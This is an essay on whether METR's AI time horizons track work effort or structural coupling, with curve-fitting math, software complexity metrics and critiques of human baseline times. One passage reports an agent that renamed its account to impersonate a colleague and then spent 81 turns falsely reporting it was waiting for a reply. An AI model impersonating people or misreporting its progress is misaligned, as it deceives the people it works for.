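# Do AI time horizons measure effort or structural complexity?

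## What a time horizon is and what it might be measuring

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the same task. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run code, edit files, read the results and act on them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against release dates is now often cited in arguments about how fast AI is improving.

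Hours are an attractive unit because everyone has some feel for an hour's work. But a day of programming can consist of unrelated small repairs or of a single change that must be made consistently in dozens of places. METR's time horizon might track elapsed effort, which is the amount of work in a task, or structural complexity, which is how many of the task's parts constrain one another and how those constraints are arranged. Longer tasks usually have more of both. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures the property people take it to measure.

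### From timed people to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They start with tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

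METR then pays skilled people, whom it calls baseliners, to attempt the tasks while it times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. They start each task without prior context. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, a "two-hour task" is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer than for someone who already knows the project.

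METR calculates the human time for a task as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of their n times. If three baseliners finish in one, two and four hours, the product is eight and the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. A fourth baseliner who gives up after six hours doesn't change the result, because METR drops failures. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but concedes that the measured lengths would rise if a failed six-hour attempt were treated as evidence that the task takes more than six hours.

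Researchers estimated the human times for 21 tasks in the original suite instead of measuring them. Every task from RE-Bench, a set of hard machine-learning research problems, is assigned the same human time of eight hours. An agent passes one of these tasks if it reaches the average score of people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

Next come the agents. Each attempts every task about eight times, and METR records passes and failures. For each agent it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

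p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task in a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variants of one problem do not dominate the fit.

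For an agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1, a one-hour task has t/h = 1/4, so p = 1/1.25, or 80%. On a four-hour task p is 50%, by the definition of h, and on an eight-hour task it is 1/3. With β = 2, p is still 50% on the four-hour task, but it rises to 94% on the one-hour task and drops to 20% on the eight-hour task. In general, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is one hour for this agent when β = 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1.

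The formula's only information about a task is t, the time a person took to do it. How many files the task touches, whether its parts depend on one another and how soon a mistake shows up affect the prediction only through their effect on t.

### Human time, running time and steps

In its note on limitations, METR describes the time horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A twelve-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a person twelve hours, not to how long the agent works unattended. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite.

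A horizon can also be measured in steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to get from the starting state to a finished job. This number is a property of the task, regardless of who attempts it. An agent can take far more steps than the task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of steps needed the required horizon and the number actually taken the realized horizon, and points out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty.

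In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for an answer. The run lasted 22 minutes and included 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. The task was long in realized steps but short in required steps, and a person who messaged the right colleague might have finished it in minutes.

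A task can also take a human a long time but require few steps. A bug that takes a day to find may need only a one-character fix, which someone who already knew where to look could make in very few steps.

A task can score high on any of these scales and have almost no structure. For example, it may require a thousand steps that are unrelated to one another. Wang and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they reserve "long-horizon" for tasks whose outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from errors across repeated interactions. Because this definition is structural, a two-hour task can meet it even when a two-hundred-hour task does not.

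### The task suite and the latest figures

The March 2025 suite held 170 tasks: 97 from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks running from one minute to 30 hours; seven from RE-Bench; and 66 "software atomic actions", single steps of one to thirty seconds that METR wrote to measure older and weaker models. On this suite, Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 110 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). Growth then sped up. According to METR's January note, horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, doubling roughly every three and a half months. That rate multiplies the horizon by about eleven in a year, compared with about 3.4 at the earlier rate.

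Agents soon began to run out of tasks they could not complete. In January 2026 METR moved to version 1.1 of the suite, which has 228 tasks, made up of 66 atomic actions (the same number as before), 157 tasks from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours on this version. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the interval around that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours, and adds that the longest tasks are few and that their human times are more often guesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

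The November 2026 update added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update also covers more open-ended work, where the models did less well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

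Horizons measured on different versions of the task suite are not strictly comparable, because differences between them reflect the choice of tasks as well as improvements in agents. Statistical reanalyses give further reasons for caution about single figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time is much more robust than any one model's horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks.

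### Two readings of the same number

On the first reading, a time horizon measures how much work an agent can do before something goes wrong. Each additional hour is another chance to make a mistake, and the kind of work matters little on average. The simplest version gives the agent a constant chance of failure per unit of work. On the second reading, the horizon measures how much coupling an agent can handle. Two parts of a task are coupled if they have to stay consistent with each other when one changes. On this view, agents fail long tasks because long tasks tend to have more coupled parts, and agents would have much less trouble with a long task that had no coupling.

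Two jobs might each take a skilled programmer eight hours. The first is a list of 48 unrelated ten-minute fixes, such as correcting a misspelt label, a broken link or a wrong default setting. The second is a migration in which a company's software must switch from storing customer numbers as integers to storing them as text, and 48 places in the code that read, write, compare or sort those numbers have to agree on the new form. Either job counts as done only if all 48 parts are right.

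For an agent with an eight-hour horizon, the curve gives a 50% chance of success on both jobs, because it depends only on t, which is eight hours for each.

On a structural account, the two jobs differ in how their steps depend on one another. In the list of fixes, a mistake in the seventh doesn't affect the thirty-first, and the agent can forget each fix once it is done. Success depends on how reliably the agent can complete a ten-minute fix. If it gets 99.9% of such fixes right, independently of one another, it completes the whole list 95% of the time; at 98%, it does so 38% of the time. In the migration, the fortieth edit can be sensible on its own and still be wrong, because it strips leading zeros that the agent decided to keep in the third. The agent has to remember its early decisions through to the end or look them up again at the right moment.

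The migration is not necessarily harder. If one written rule settles the new format, each of the 48 places only has to match that rule, which gives 48 constraints. If every place has to match every other directly, there are 48 × 47 / 2 = 1,128 constraints, one for each pair. Feedback also matters, because a compiler that lists every mismatch turns much of the migration into following instructions, while the fixes may have no such help. A structural account predicts that success will differ with how the constraints are arranged, so we need to know the arrangement to predict which task will have the higher success rate.

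METR would not count the list of fixes as an eight-hour task. METR says its tasks are coherent units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule is sensible, but it has the awkward consequence that the prediction depends on where one task ends and the next begins. The curve for the eight-hour agent (with β = 1) gives a 98% chance of success on a single ten-minute fix, which implies a 37% chance of 48 independent successes in a row. If the same list is entered as one task, the curve gives 50%. Although the formula ignores coupling, METR decides what counts as one task partly by looking at structure.

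The rule also makes the two readings harder to tell apart using METR's own data. METR's prototypical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. If the suite's longer tasks are like this, coupling increases with length, and both readings predict that success rates will fall as tasks get longer.

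A defender of human time can make the good reply that coupling slows people down too. Each edit in the migration might take two minutes by itself, which makes about an hour and a half of editing. The other six and a half hours go on finding the places to edit, working out what depends on what, and checking, so the eight-hour total already reflects the structure. The structural reading adds something to human time only if coupling affects agents differently than it affects people. Agents could handle it better or worse. An agent can search a million lines of code in seconds and does not get bored by the thirtieth edit, but it may lose track of a decision that a person would still remember after a lunch break.

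Varying human time and coupling separately would distinguish the effort reading from the structural one. When tasks take humans equally long, the effort reading predicts that agents will do about as well on tightly coupled tasks as on loosely coupled ones, while the structural reading predicts a difference. When coupling stays the same, the effort reading predicts that adding unrelated work will lower success at the rate the curve describes. The structural reading predicts a milder decline, set by the agent's reliability on the separate pieces.

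METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time alone determined difficulty, GPT-5 should have succeeded about half the time on most of these tasks. Coupling may explain why it could do some tasks and not others of similar length, but so may the agent's familiarity with the subject or errors in the human times.

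### Forecasts and delegation

Forecasters extrapolate the trend in hours. Kwa and colleagues calculated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of twelve hours in February 2026, about 3.8 doublings short of a month. At one doubling every 207 days, AI would reach a month around April 2028, and at the faster pace of 2025, about a year earlier. If the horizon measures effort, the forecast applies to any month-long software job of the same general kind as the tasks in the suite. If it measures structural complexity, the forecast applies only to jobs about as coupled as those tasks. AI could then resolve a month's worth of unrelated bug reports much sooner, but take a good deal longer to manage a month-long redesign of a system that twenty other systems rely on. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most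 months-long human work requires collaboration.

The same doubt applies to forecasting models built on time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling of the horizon becomes. According to METR's note on limitations, plausible values of this parameter put the arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Later doublings should be harder if coupling grows faster than hours do, but easier if agents can learn once how to keep parts consistent and then apply that skill at any size.

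People have found such forecasts both too low and too high. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and by early March Cotra judged the year's forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasts are too high. He compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were converted from another capability index, not measured directly by METR. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which includes vague goals and missing background knowledge as well as coupling, so even a correct ratio would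 not show that structure is responsible.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when deciding which tasks to delegate to an agent. METR warns that a horizon of X hours does not make tasks under X hours safe to delegate, since some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more. For the agent with a four-hour horizon in the example above, the formula gives a 98% horizon of about five minutes, and METR doubts that anyone can measure reliability that high with the tasks available. Strong general scores are little help in deciding what to delegate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

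Structure also changes what a manager can do about failures. A manager with the 48 unrelated fixes can give each one to a separate agent, check each result separately and redo any that are wrong. At 98% reliability, that will be about one fix on average. If one of the 48 edits in the migration is wrong, checking each edit separately may not reveal the error.

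## Measures of software complexity and their link to human working time

Comparing the migration with the 48 separate fixes requires a score for how coupled each job is. Software engineers have worked on such scores since the 1970s, mostly to find which parts of a program will take the most work to change. They checked the scores against bugs, maintenance records and working time, so their results also help show how much of a programmer's time is spent dealing with structure.

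### Counting inside a piece of code

The best-known score is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Code Is Equal*, define it as the number of independent execution paths through a program. To calculate it, draw the program as a graph with a node for each step and an arrow for each possible move from one step to the next. The complexity is E − N + 2, where E is the number of arrows and N the number of nodes. This function works out a delivery charge:

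```
def postage(items, express):
    cost = 4
    for item in items:
        if item.fragile:
            cost = cost + 2
    if express:
        cost = cost * 2
    return cost
```

The graph has seven nodes: the starting cost, the loop test, the fragility test, the surcharge, the express test, the doubling and the return. Nine arrows join them, so the complexity is 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. For simple functions like this one, counting the decision points (one "for" and two "ifs") and adding one gives the same answer.

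Cyclomatic complexity ignores nesting. In *Cognitive Complexity*, Campbell (2018) proposed a score that adds one for each break in the straight-line flow and one more for each level of nesting around that break. The postage function also scores 4 on this measure: one for the loop, two for the test inside it and one for the express test. The score would be 3 if the loop and the two tests came one after another, and 6 if each were nested inside the one before. Cyclomatic complexity is 4 for all three versions.

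Maurice Halstead's 1977 measures count tokens instead of paths. Operators are symbols that do something, such as = and *, and operands are the things they act on. The line "cost = cost * 2" has two operators and three operands, which makes five tokens, four of them distinct. The line's volume is the number of tokens times the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct tokens, or 5 × log₂ 4 = 10. Its difficulty is half the number of distinct operators times the average number of appearances per operand, or (2/2) × (3/2) = 1.5. Its effort is volume times difficulty, or 15. To predict how many seconds a programmer would need, Halstead divided effort by 18, the psychologist John Stroud's figure for mental discriminations per second, which gives a little under one second for this line. The formula is an early attempt to derive human time from code, and it does not account for whether one part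 of a program has to agree with another.

None of these scores would distinguish the two eight-hour jobs. All 48 edits in the migration could be in functions with a single path. Each function would then have a cyclomatic complexity of 1, whether or not its edit had to match the other 47.

### Counting dependencies between parts

*A Metrics Suite for Object Oriented Design* (Chidamber and Kemerer, 1994) defines six metrics, two of which measure coupling, or the links between classes. A class groups data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. Coupling between objects (CBO) is the number of other classes that a class is linked to. Response for a class (RFC) is the number of distinct methods that may run when another part of the program calls on the class, counting its own methods and the ones they call directly. If an invoice class has four methods, which between them call three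 methods of a customer class and two of a tax class, its RFC is nine.

Both metrics cover only direct neighbours, although a change can affect modules further away. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2006) also includes indirect dependencies. It starts from a design structure matrix, a grid with the system's modules along both sides and a mark wherever the module in the row depends on the module in the column. It then marks the indirect dependencies and counts every module as reaching itself. Propagation cost is the share of cells that are marked.

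Take a shop's software with four modules. Orders depends on pricing, pricing depends on currency, and reports depends on currency. Once the indirect link from orders to currency is in place, the grid looks like this:

| | Orders | Pricing | Currency | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pricing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Currency | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Eight of the 16 cells have a mark, so the propagation cost is 50%. A change to a randomly chosen module could affect half the system on average. Suppose a programmer then makes the currency module look something up in orders. This closes a loop, so orders, pricing and currency can all reach one another, and reports can reach all three. That one new dependency raises the count to 13 and the propagation cost to 81%. Redesigns can also greatly reduce propagation cost. MacCormack and colleagues found that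 when developers reorganised the Mozilla web browser in 1998, its propagation cost fell from about 17% to under 3%.

Propagation cost distinguishes the two eight-hour jobs. If each of the 48 unrelated fixes is its own module, each module reaches only itself, and propagation cost is 1/48, or about 2%. If the 48 places in the migration all depend on one written rule, there are 49 modules and 97 of the 2,401 cells are marked, so it is about 4%. If every place depends directly on every other, it is 100%. However, the measure weights a dependency on something that never changes the same as one on something that changes every week.

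*Task Complexity* (Wood, 1986) makes a similar distinction for work of any kind. Component complexity is the number of distinct acts a task requires and the number of distinct pieces of information the worker must take in. Coordinative complexity, the closest match to structural complexity, concerns how the acts relate to one another, including their order and timing. Dynamic complexity comes from changes in the world that alter those relations during the work. The list of fixes and the migration could have the same component complexity, but the migration has more coordinative complexity. If colleagues kept adding new uses of customer numbers during the migration, it would have dynamic complexity as well. Kwa and colleagues report that the task environments in METR's suite typically stay the same unless the agent changes them, so the suite has little dynamic complexity.

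Wood's scheme describes the task, while software metrics describe the code, which is a poor guide to the task it was written for. Twist and colleagues used programming-contest problems that each had thousands of accepted solutions. For each problem, they ranked the solutions by cyclomatic complexity and picked five, from the simplest to the most complex. These five differ in complexity even though they all solve the same problem. Scoring METR's tasks by their code therefore requires choosing between the code the agent starts with, a reference solution and the difference between the two, and the choice may change which task looks more complex.

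### The size confound

Long functions usually have more branches than short ones, and large classes have more links to other classes. A metric may therefore seem to predict bugs only because more code contains more bugs. Twist and colleagues paired cyclomatic complexity with a count of logical lines for this reason. In a 2001 study, El Emam and colleagues controlled for class size and found that most of the Chidamber–Kemerer metrics no longer predicted faults. A later survey of 72 studies found that ranking modules by size alone did as well as or better than most of the sophisticated prediction models.

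The usual check is a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two variables are related after removing what each shares with a third. Suppose a metric correlates at 0.39 with maintenance trouble and at 0.87 with lines of code, and lines of code correlate at 0.42 with trouble. Size alone would produce a correlation of 0.87 × 0.42 = 0.37 between the metric and trouble. Subtracting that from 0.39 leaves 0.02, which rescales to a partial correlation of about 0.05.

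Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, report a drop of this size for cyclomatic complexity. They studied 118 components from 18 open-source projects. Each component was a piece of code that connects a language model's prompt to the tools the model can use. They scored the components on 11 traditional metrics and 41 new ones, some of which measure the prompts instead of the code. They took three outcomes for each component from the projects' change histories: the number of elements developers had to fix at least twice, the number of calendar months in which anyone changed the component, and the number of different people who changed it. Ten of the 52 metrics had a statistically significant correlation with all three outcomes after controlling for lines of code.

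With the control, cyclomatic complexity's average correlation with the three outcomes fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Halstead's volume fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and RFC from 0.49 to 0.30, and both passed. CBO is a coupling metric like RFC, but its correlation after the control was only 0.03. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues calculated it by counting a component's distinct imports, which is a crude measure of dependencies. The strongest metrics were new ones that counted distinct things a component has to manage, such as its separate stores of memory (0.40).

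Xu and colleagues say most of the failed metrics were really measuring size, but their own breakdown seems to show that most captured style instead of complexity. One of these counted how many aspects of a model's behaviour a prompt specifies, and components that scored higher on it needed slightly less maintenance. Cyclomatic complexity also did better on some outcomes than its average suggests. After the control, it still correlated at 0.19 with repeated bug fixes, just above the 0.18 needed for statistical significance, but at roughly zero with the number of months and the number of authors. Repeated fixes are probably the best sign of difficulty among the three, because a popular project attracts many contributors however simple its code is. However, when Xu and colleagues tested 20 components from six other projects, the correlation for RFC was only 0.08, and those for cyclomatic complexity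 and Halstead's metrics turned negative.

This study has no data on how long programmers worked, so it can't show how complexity affects working time. Controlling for size can also remove some of the real effect of structure along with the spurious part, because a tangled design often needs extra code to keep its parts consistent. The same problem arises when comparing tasks of equal human time to see whether coupling matters for agents. If coupling is one of the reasons the tasks took people so long, holding human time constant hides some of its effect.

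### How much structure human time already contains

In experiments where people read short pieces of code, there is some link between the code's structure and the time they take to understand it. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets from earlier studies. Snippets with higher cognitive complexity took longer to understand, but results on whether people understood them correctly were mixed. Scalabrino and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tried 121 metrics and found none that tracked understanding well.

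Counting structures may be too coarse a way to measure how hard code is to understand. Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson (2019), in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, had 220 professional programmers interpret snippets that did similar things in different ways. Loops were significantly harder than "if" statements, although each adds one to cyclomatic complexity. Loops that counted down took slightly longer than loops that counted up, while loops with unusual limits caused many more errors. The time a person takes therefore doesn't fully predict how likely they are to make a mistake, which matters for a benchmark that uses people's times to predict agents' errors. The snippets all fit on a screen, so the experiments provide little evidence about dependencies spread across a large system.

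Sturtevant (2013), in *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, studied eight versions of a commercial product. Sturtevant mapped the direct and indirect dependencies between files, then compared developers' work in the tangled core with work at the edges. Differences in architectural complexity could account for a 50% drop in productivity and a threefold rise in defect density. At half the productivity, the same amount of code takes twice as long to write, so structure had a large effect on human time in this firm. However, these figures compare extremes, and they measure productivity in lines of code, which can undervalue work in the core. A five-line change there may take a day and be worth more than 200 lines elsewhere.

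Cost estimators have built structure into their formulas for decades. COCOMO II, a model that Barry Boehm and colleagues published in 2000, predicts the effort a software project will take:

person-months = 2.94 × size^E × (a product of multipliers)

Size is measured in thousands of lines of code. The exponent E ranges from 0.91 to about 1.23, depending on five ratings that include how familiar the kind of project is and how thoroughly the team has worked out its architecture. With average ratings, E is 1.10, so doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2.14. With the worst ratings, it multiplies the effort by 2.34. One would expect an exponent above 1 if larger systems have more connections per line, but larger teams also spend more time talking to each other.

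One of the multipliers depends on the product's complexity and ranges from 0.73 for the simplest products to 1.74 for the most complex. The most complex product could therefore take 2.4 times as long as the simplest with the same number of lines. The rating covers difficult calculations and awkward hardware as well as complicated control flow, so coupling accounts for only part of that range.

All this supports the argument that human working time already reflects the difficulty that structure adds. But it reflects how much structure slows people down, and the effect on an agent may differ. Take an agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1. On a loosely coupled task that takes a person two hours, METR's curve gives it a 67% chance of success. Suppose a tightly coupled version of the same task takes a person four hours. If the agent succeeds on that version half the time, human time has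 captured the whole effect of the coupling. If it succeeds 30% of the time, coupling hinders the agent more than the increase in human time predicts, and if it succeeds 60% of the time, coupling hinders it less. We can't tell from the software metrics which of these is true, because their evidence comes from people.

### Familiarity with the code

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR compared its contractors with its own staff on issues from one of its internal code repositories. The staff were the repository's maintainers and had solved the issues as part of their normal work. They graded every solution by hand, from 0 for one that needed fundamental rework to 1 for one they could merge unchanged. Kwa and colleagues give times for both groups on four issues, and they also ran agents on them, including one built on OpenAI's o1:

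| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: an error caused by a missing folder | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| 8: reweighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| 9-2: one half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0.85 |
| 11: simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

METR calculated that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The smallest ratio is for issue 8, where the contractor's work still needed changes before anyone could merge it, so the real gap there is probably larger. The contractor on issue 9-2 worked on a slightly different version.

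The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Kwa and colleagues put o1's horizon at 39 minutes. With that horizon and a β of 1, the maintainers' times imply an average success rate of 83% on these four issues, and the contractors' times imply 31%. o1's average score was 0.43. A score that gives partial credit isn't quite a success rate, and four issues are very few, but the maintainers' times clearly predict too much success. Neither set of times explains the differences between issues. Three of the issues took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor between 69 and 93 minutes. o1 did well on two of them and made no progress on the third, which involved ten files.

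Agents and contractors also seem to have had trouble for different reasons. According to Kwa and colleagues, the contractors often didn't know the tools and techniques that the repository used. The agents had this knowledge, but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase. A contractor's 93 minutes can therefore include an hour spent gaining knowledge that any language model already has, as well as time spent working out how the code fits together, and only the latter relates to structure.

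Albanie, in a comment on the paper, attributes the gap mainly to onboarding, which the maintainers had done long before and the contractors had to do during the task. If so, a newcomer's working time depends more on the system's structure than a maintainer's does, because the newcomer has to discover dependencies that the maintainer remembers. COCOMO II also has a multiplier for experience, but it changes the effort by a factor of only about 1.5 between a team with two months' experience of the kind of application and one with six years'. It covers projects that last for months, so the time spent learning is spread over much more work than in a five-minute fix.

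In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin treats the gap as strong evidence that METR's human times, and therefore its horizons, are inflated. If a contractor needs five hours for a task that a more expert engineer could do in one, an agent that completes it has replaced one hour of that engineer's work. Witkin adds that METR paid its baseliners by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest on each task, so most would have made more money by working slowly. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects to METR's remedy, which was to choose tasks that need little context. Most software work needs a lot of context, so on this view METR should have used tasks that need it and timed people who already had it.

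METR accepts much of this, and says on its time-horizon page that its estimates "likely overestimate how long a human expert takes". But Kwa and colleagues note that their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times. They also say that the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to another task, which is the opposite of what Witkin expects. Because METR keeps only the successful attempts, this would also tend to shorten the measured times.

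In METR's recordings of 50 baseline attempts, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the tasks, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. The human time for a short task can therefore be mostly overhead, which makes it a poor measure of either the amount of work in the task or its structure.

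If the inflation were the same at every task length, horizons would be too long by a constant factor and the doubling time would be correct. Witkin argues that it is greater for long tasks, because specialists might finish those in far less time while very short tasks can't get much shorter, so the real trend would be slower than METR's. METR's limited evidence suggests the opposite. METR timed its baseliners on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports for which annotators had estimated how long an engineer with a few hours' knowledge of the code would need. The four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and the two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours each. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have added a lot of time to the short tasks and almost none to the long ones. If so, horizons based on the times of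 people who know the code would have grown faster than METR's. Six tasks are too few to establish this, and the annotators may just have underestimated the short tasks.

ErnestScribbler tested how much errors in the human times affect the horizons and their doubling time. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, it could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the human times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the rest. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias.

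## What the shape of the success curve can reveal

Even perfect human times wouldn't settle whether time horizons measure effort or structural complexity, because a time horizon is only one point on the curve of success rate against task length, but the rest of the curve might help. If an agent has a small chance of going wrong in every minute of work, its success rate should fall steadily as tasks get longer. If it fails because of the number of parts it has to keep consistent, its success rate should hold up on short tasks and then drop sharply, because the number of possible links between parts grows faster than the number of parts. Several researchers have looked for these patterns in METR's data.

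### A constant chance of failure per minute

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) gives the clearest version of the effort reading. It uses the hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is roughly the same in every minute of every task, where minutes measure human time, not the agent's running time.

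Suppose an agent gets through each minute with probability q, independently of the other minutes. It then completes a task of t minutes with probability q^t. If h is the length at which this equals one half, then q = (1/2)^(1/h), and the chance of success is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The time horizon h is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 25% of eight-hour tasks and 12.5% of twelve-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both.

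Setting S(t) equal to any other success rate p gives a horizon of h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the faster pace since 2025, the delay would be under two years.

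On this model, the chance of success depends only on the total human time, which is true of no other shape of curve. A 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, and a 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks all have the same chance of success. It therefore doesn't matter whether we enter the list of 48 unrelated fixes as one task or as 48. Either way, an agent with an eight-hour half-life gets a single ten-minute fix right 98.6% of the time and all 48 right 50% of the time.

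Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents, without a formal statistical comparison. They fitted about as well overall as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one parameter per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.25, and the exponential model predicts 0.32, a difference within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents seldom recover from mistakes.

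People did not fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks and still more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. Ord mistakenly gives the model's prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%, and the discrepancy is much larger than he suggests. People may be better at correcting earlier errors. The data may instead mix people of different ability, with the weaker ones accounting for most of the failures on short tasks and the stronger ones for most of the successes on long tasks.

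### Fits that suggest a declining hazard

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the scale, and the shape κ sets how the hazard changes with task length. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the half-life model. The hazard rises if κ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1, as the risk of death does for a newborn that has survived its first weeks. With a κ of 0.6, an agent with a four-hour horizon has a 35% chance of success on an eight-hour task, compared with 25% under the half-life model, and a 63% chance on a two-hour task, compared with 71%.

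Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This would mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an agent keeps a higher background rate of failure. Better models had lower hazards overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, mainly because Hamilton's κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

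If coupling makes agents fail, the hazard should rise as a task goes on. In the 48-part migration, for example, the second edit has to be consistent with one earlier edit, while the fortieth has to be consistent with 39. A hazard that actually fell during a task would therefore count against the structural reading.

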